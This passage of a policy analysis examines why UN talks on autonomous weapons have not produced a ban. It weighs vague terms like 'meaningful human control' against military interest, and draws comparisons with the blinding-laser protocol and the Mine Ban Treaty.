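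The best evidence for the charge comes from the September session, where American and Russian diplomats reportedly forced the removal of several concrete safeguards while the general reference to "control and human judgment" stayed in the text. This suggests they could accept a broad phrase but not specific duties attached to it.

The two explanations are compatible on this point. The American and Russian delegations got their power from the consensus rule, which let them delete what they disliked, including safeguards the majority could otherwise have kept. The vague phrase made their position more comfortable because it left something all 128 members could sign. Without it, the session might have ended with no agreement, and it would have been easier to see who was responsible.

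Military interest in autonomous weapons has also probably grown during the talks. When informal meetings began in 2014, a ban would mostly have affected future weapons. By October 2026, Løvold was citing reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Such deaths strengthen the case for rules, but armies that already depend on a weapon have more to lose from a ban.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

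Two older treaties help separate the effect of wording from the effect of military interest. CCW members adopted the protocol on blinding lasers by consensus in October 1995, so a ban is possible under the consensus rule. The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses.

The definition is narrow as well as precise. It excludes blindness caused incidentally by the lawful use of other lasers, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Few armies depended on weapons meant to blind people. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but changed its policy only weeks before the conference, which removed a likely veto.

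Those who think vague wording lets states avoid prohibitions can point out that diplomats succeeded once they had a specific weapon to prohibit. A phrase like "appropriate care in the use of lasers" might well have produced no ban. But the fact that militaries gave up little explains the ban at least as well, because a precise definition would not have helped if the Pentagon had still wanted the weapon. Agreement may also have partly produced the clear wording, since governments willing to give up a weapon have less reason to describe it vaguely.

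Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers, which are defined by one effect on the human body. They include both ship missile defenses and drones that target people, so a ban on the whole category would take away systems that many navies have relied on for decades. A separate ban on weapons that target people would be closer to the 1995 laser ban, but some armies would still be giving up a more useful weapon than they did then, now that drones kill so many soldiers.

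When consensus fails, governments can still negotiate a ban, as they did with antipersonnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to agree. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea, did not get it, and stayed out. Russia, China and India also stayed out, but more than 160 states eventually joined.

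The Mine Ban Treaty defines anti-personnel mines precisely, but the CCW's members could have used the same definition in 1996. The main changes between the failure in Geneva and the success in Oslo were the forum, its voting rule and who had to agree. This is good evidence for the rival explanation. The drawback of leaving the CCW is that the treaty does not bind several of the largest military powers, although campaigners hope it discourages them from using mines.

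Members can also leave a treaty when their interests change. The report ThePrint carried mentioned recent European withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty over Russian threats. Those governments withdrew because they decided they might need mines, not because the treaty's definition of a mine was unclear.

The two cases suggest that a ban must clearly identify what it prohibits, but that clarity is not enough. Two treaties are a small sample, and both concern simpler devices. Still, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably learn more from the change of forum in 1997 than from further debate over which adjective to use. Løvold drew that conclusion on the morning the Review Conference ended, when he wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to look elsewhere. The CCW has not banned a weapon since the laser protocol, and its only later protocol, from 2003,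 deals with explosives left behind after a war.

### The case for leaving terms open

Some lawyers and diplomats defend vagueness as a reasonable way to make law. Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who linked the popularity of "meaningful human control" to the lack of agreement on what it means, argued in 2016 that the phrase could still be useful if no interpretation of it could permit what existing humanitarian law forbids. She worried that governments might otherwise interpret an undefined principle in ways that undermined the older rules. A state could claim, for example, that an attack was acceptable because an officer had supervised it, even though the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

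Existing law sets a minimum, which prevents the phrase from making matters worse. What the phrase adds is less clear, since a government could argue that existing law is enough. Israel and Australia argue roughly this. States would still have to agree on any control they want beyond existing law, though this may be easier once they have accepted the principle.

The law of war also depends on open terms. The American delegate reminded the Geneva group in September that "feasible" is central to the duty to take precautions and appears in two of the CCW's own protocols. Nobody could list in advance every precaution possible in every battle. A commander with a day to plan can study photographs of the area and interview people who know it, while one under fire may have a minute to look at a map. "Feasible" is useful because it requires more of the first commander than of the second.

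Unlike "control", however, "feasible" limits a duty whose content is already known, because the law lists the precautions an attacker must take. The CCW's mines protocol also explains the term as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A requirement of "control and human judgment" alone doesn't specify what people must do or how much of it. The comparison therefore supports using open terms when a text attaches them to specific actions, such as setting a time limit or keeping a way to deactivate the weapon.

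Some governments deny that the phrase is vague. Panama's delegate told the group that human control was "not new or vague" but the result of more than ten years of deep discussion. That claim is only partly right. The discussions produced a good deal of shared understanding, for instance that control need not be constant or direct, but they did not resolve the case of the radar-hunting munition.

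Vague wording has also helped to build a coalition. By Automated Decision Research's count, the group of countries ready to negotiate on the Geneva text grew from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Some had not yet explicitly supported a binding instrument and might not have joined if the text had specified its legal status. This growth matters because a majority that has worked on one text for years could take it to another forum. But the 76 supported versions from before the September cuts, and they may not all be equally satisfied with what is left.

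Ukraine, where both sides in the war use increasingly autonomous drones, defended vagueness most openly. Its delegate told the group in September that control and judgment remained "not entirely defined" and that this was not necessarily a shortcoming, because the absence of a definition "can be a deliberate strategy". He did not explain whose strategy he meant or what it was for. One plausible reading is that a state at war wants to support legal limits without giving up weapons it may need against an invader.

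He immediately warned that states choosing this strategy must do so with their "eyes open", because "certain actors" could exploit a missing definition to act against the letter and spirit of humanitarian law. Ukraine therefore opposed proposals to remove the explanation of control and wanted the text to keep criteria for judging an attack, including a person's ability to determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful.

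Ukraine concedes that governments can abuse an undefined standard, but proposes a different remedy. Negotiators can leave "control" undefined if they add criteria that another government, a court or a weapons reviewer can apply. By that test, the safeguards dropped in September mattered more than any definition of "meaningful" or "appropriate" would have.
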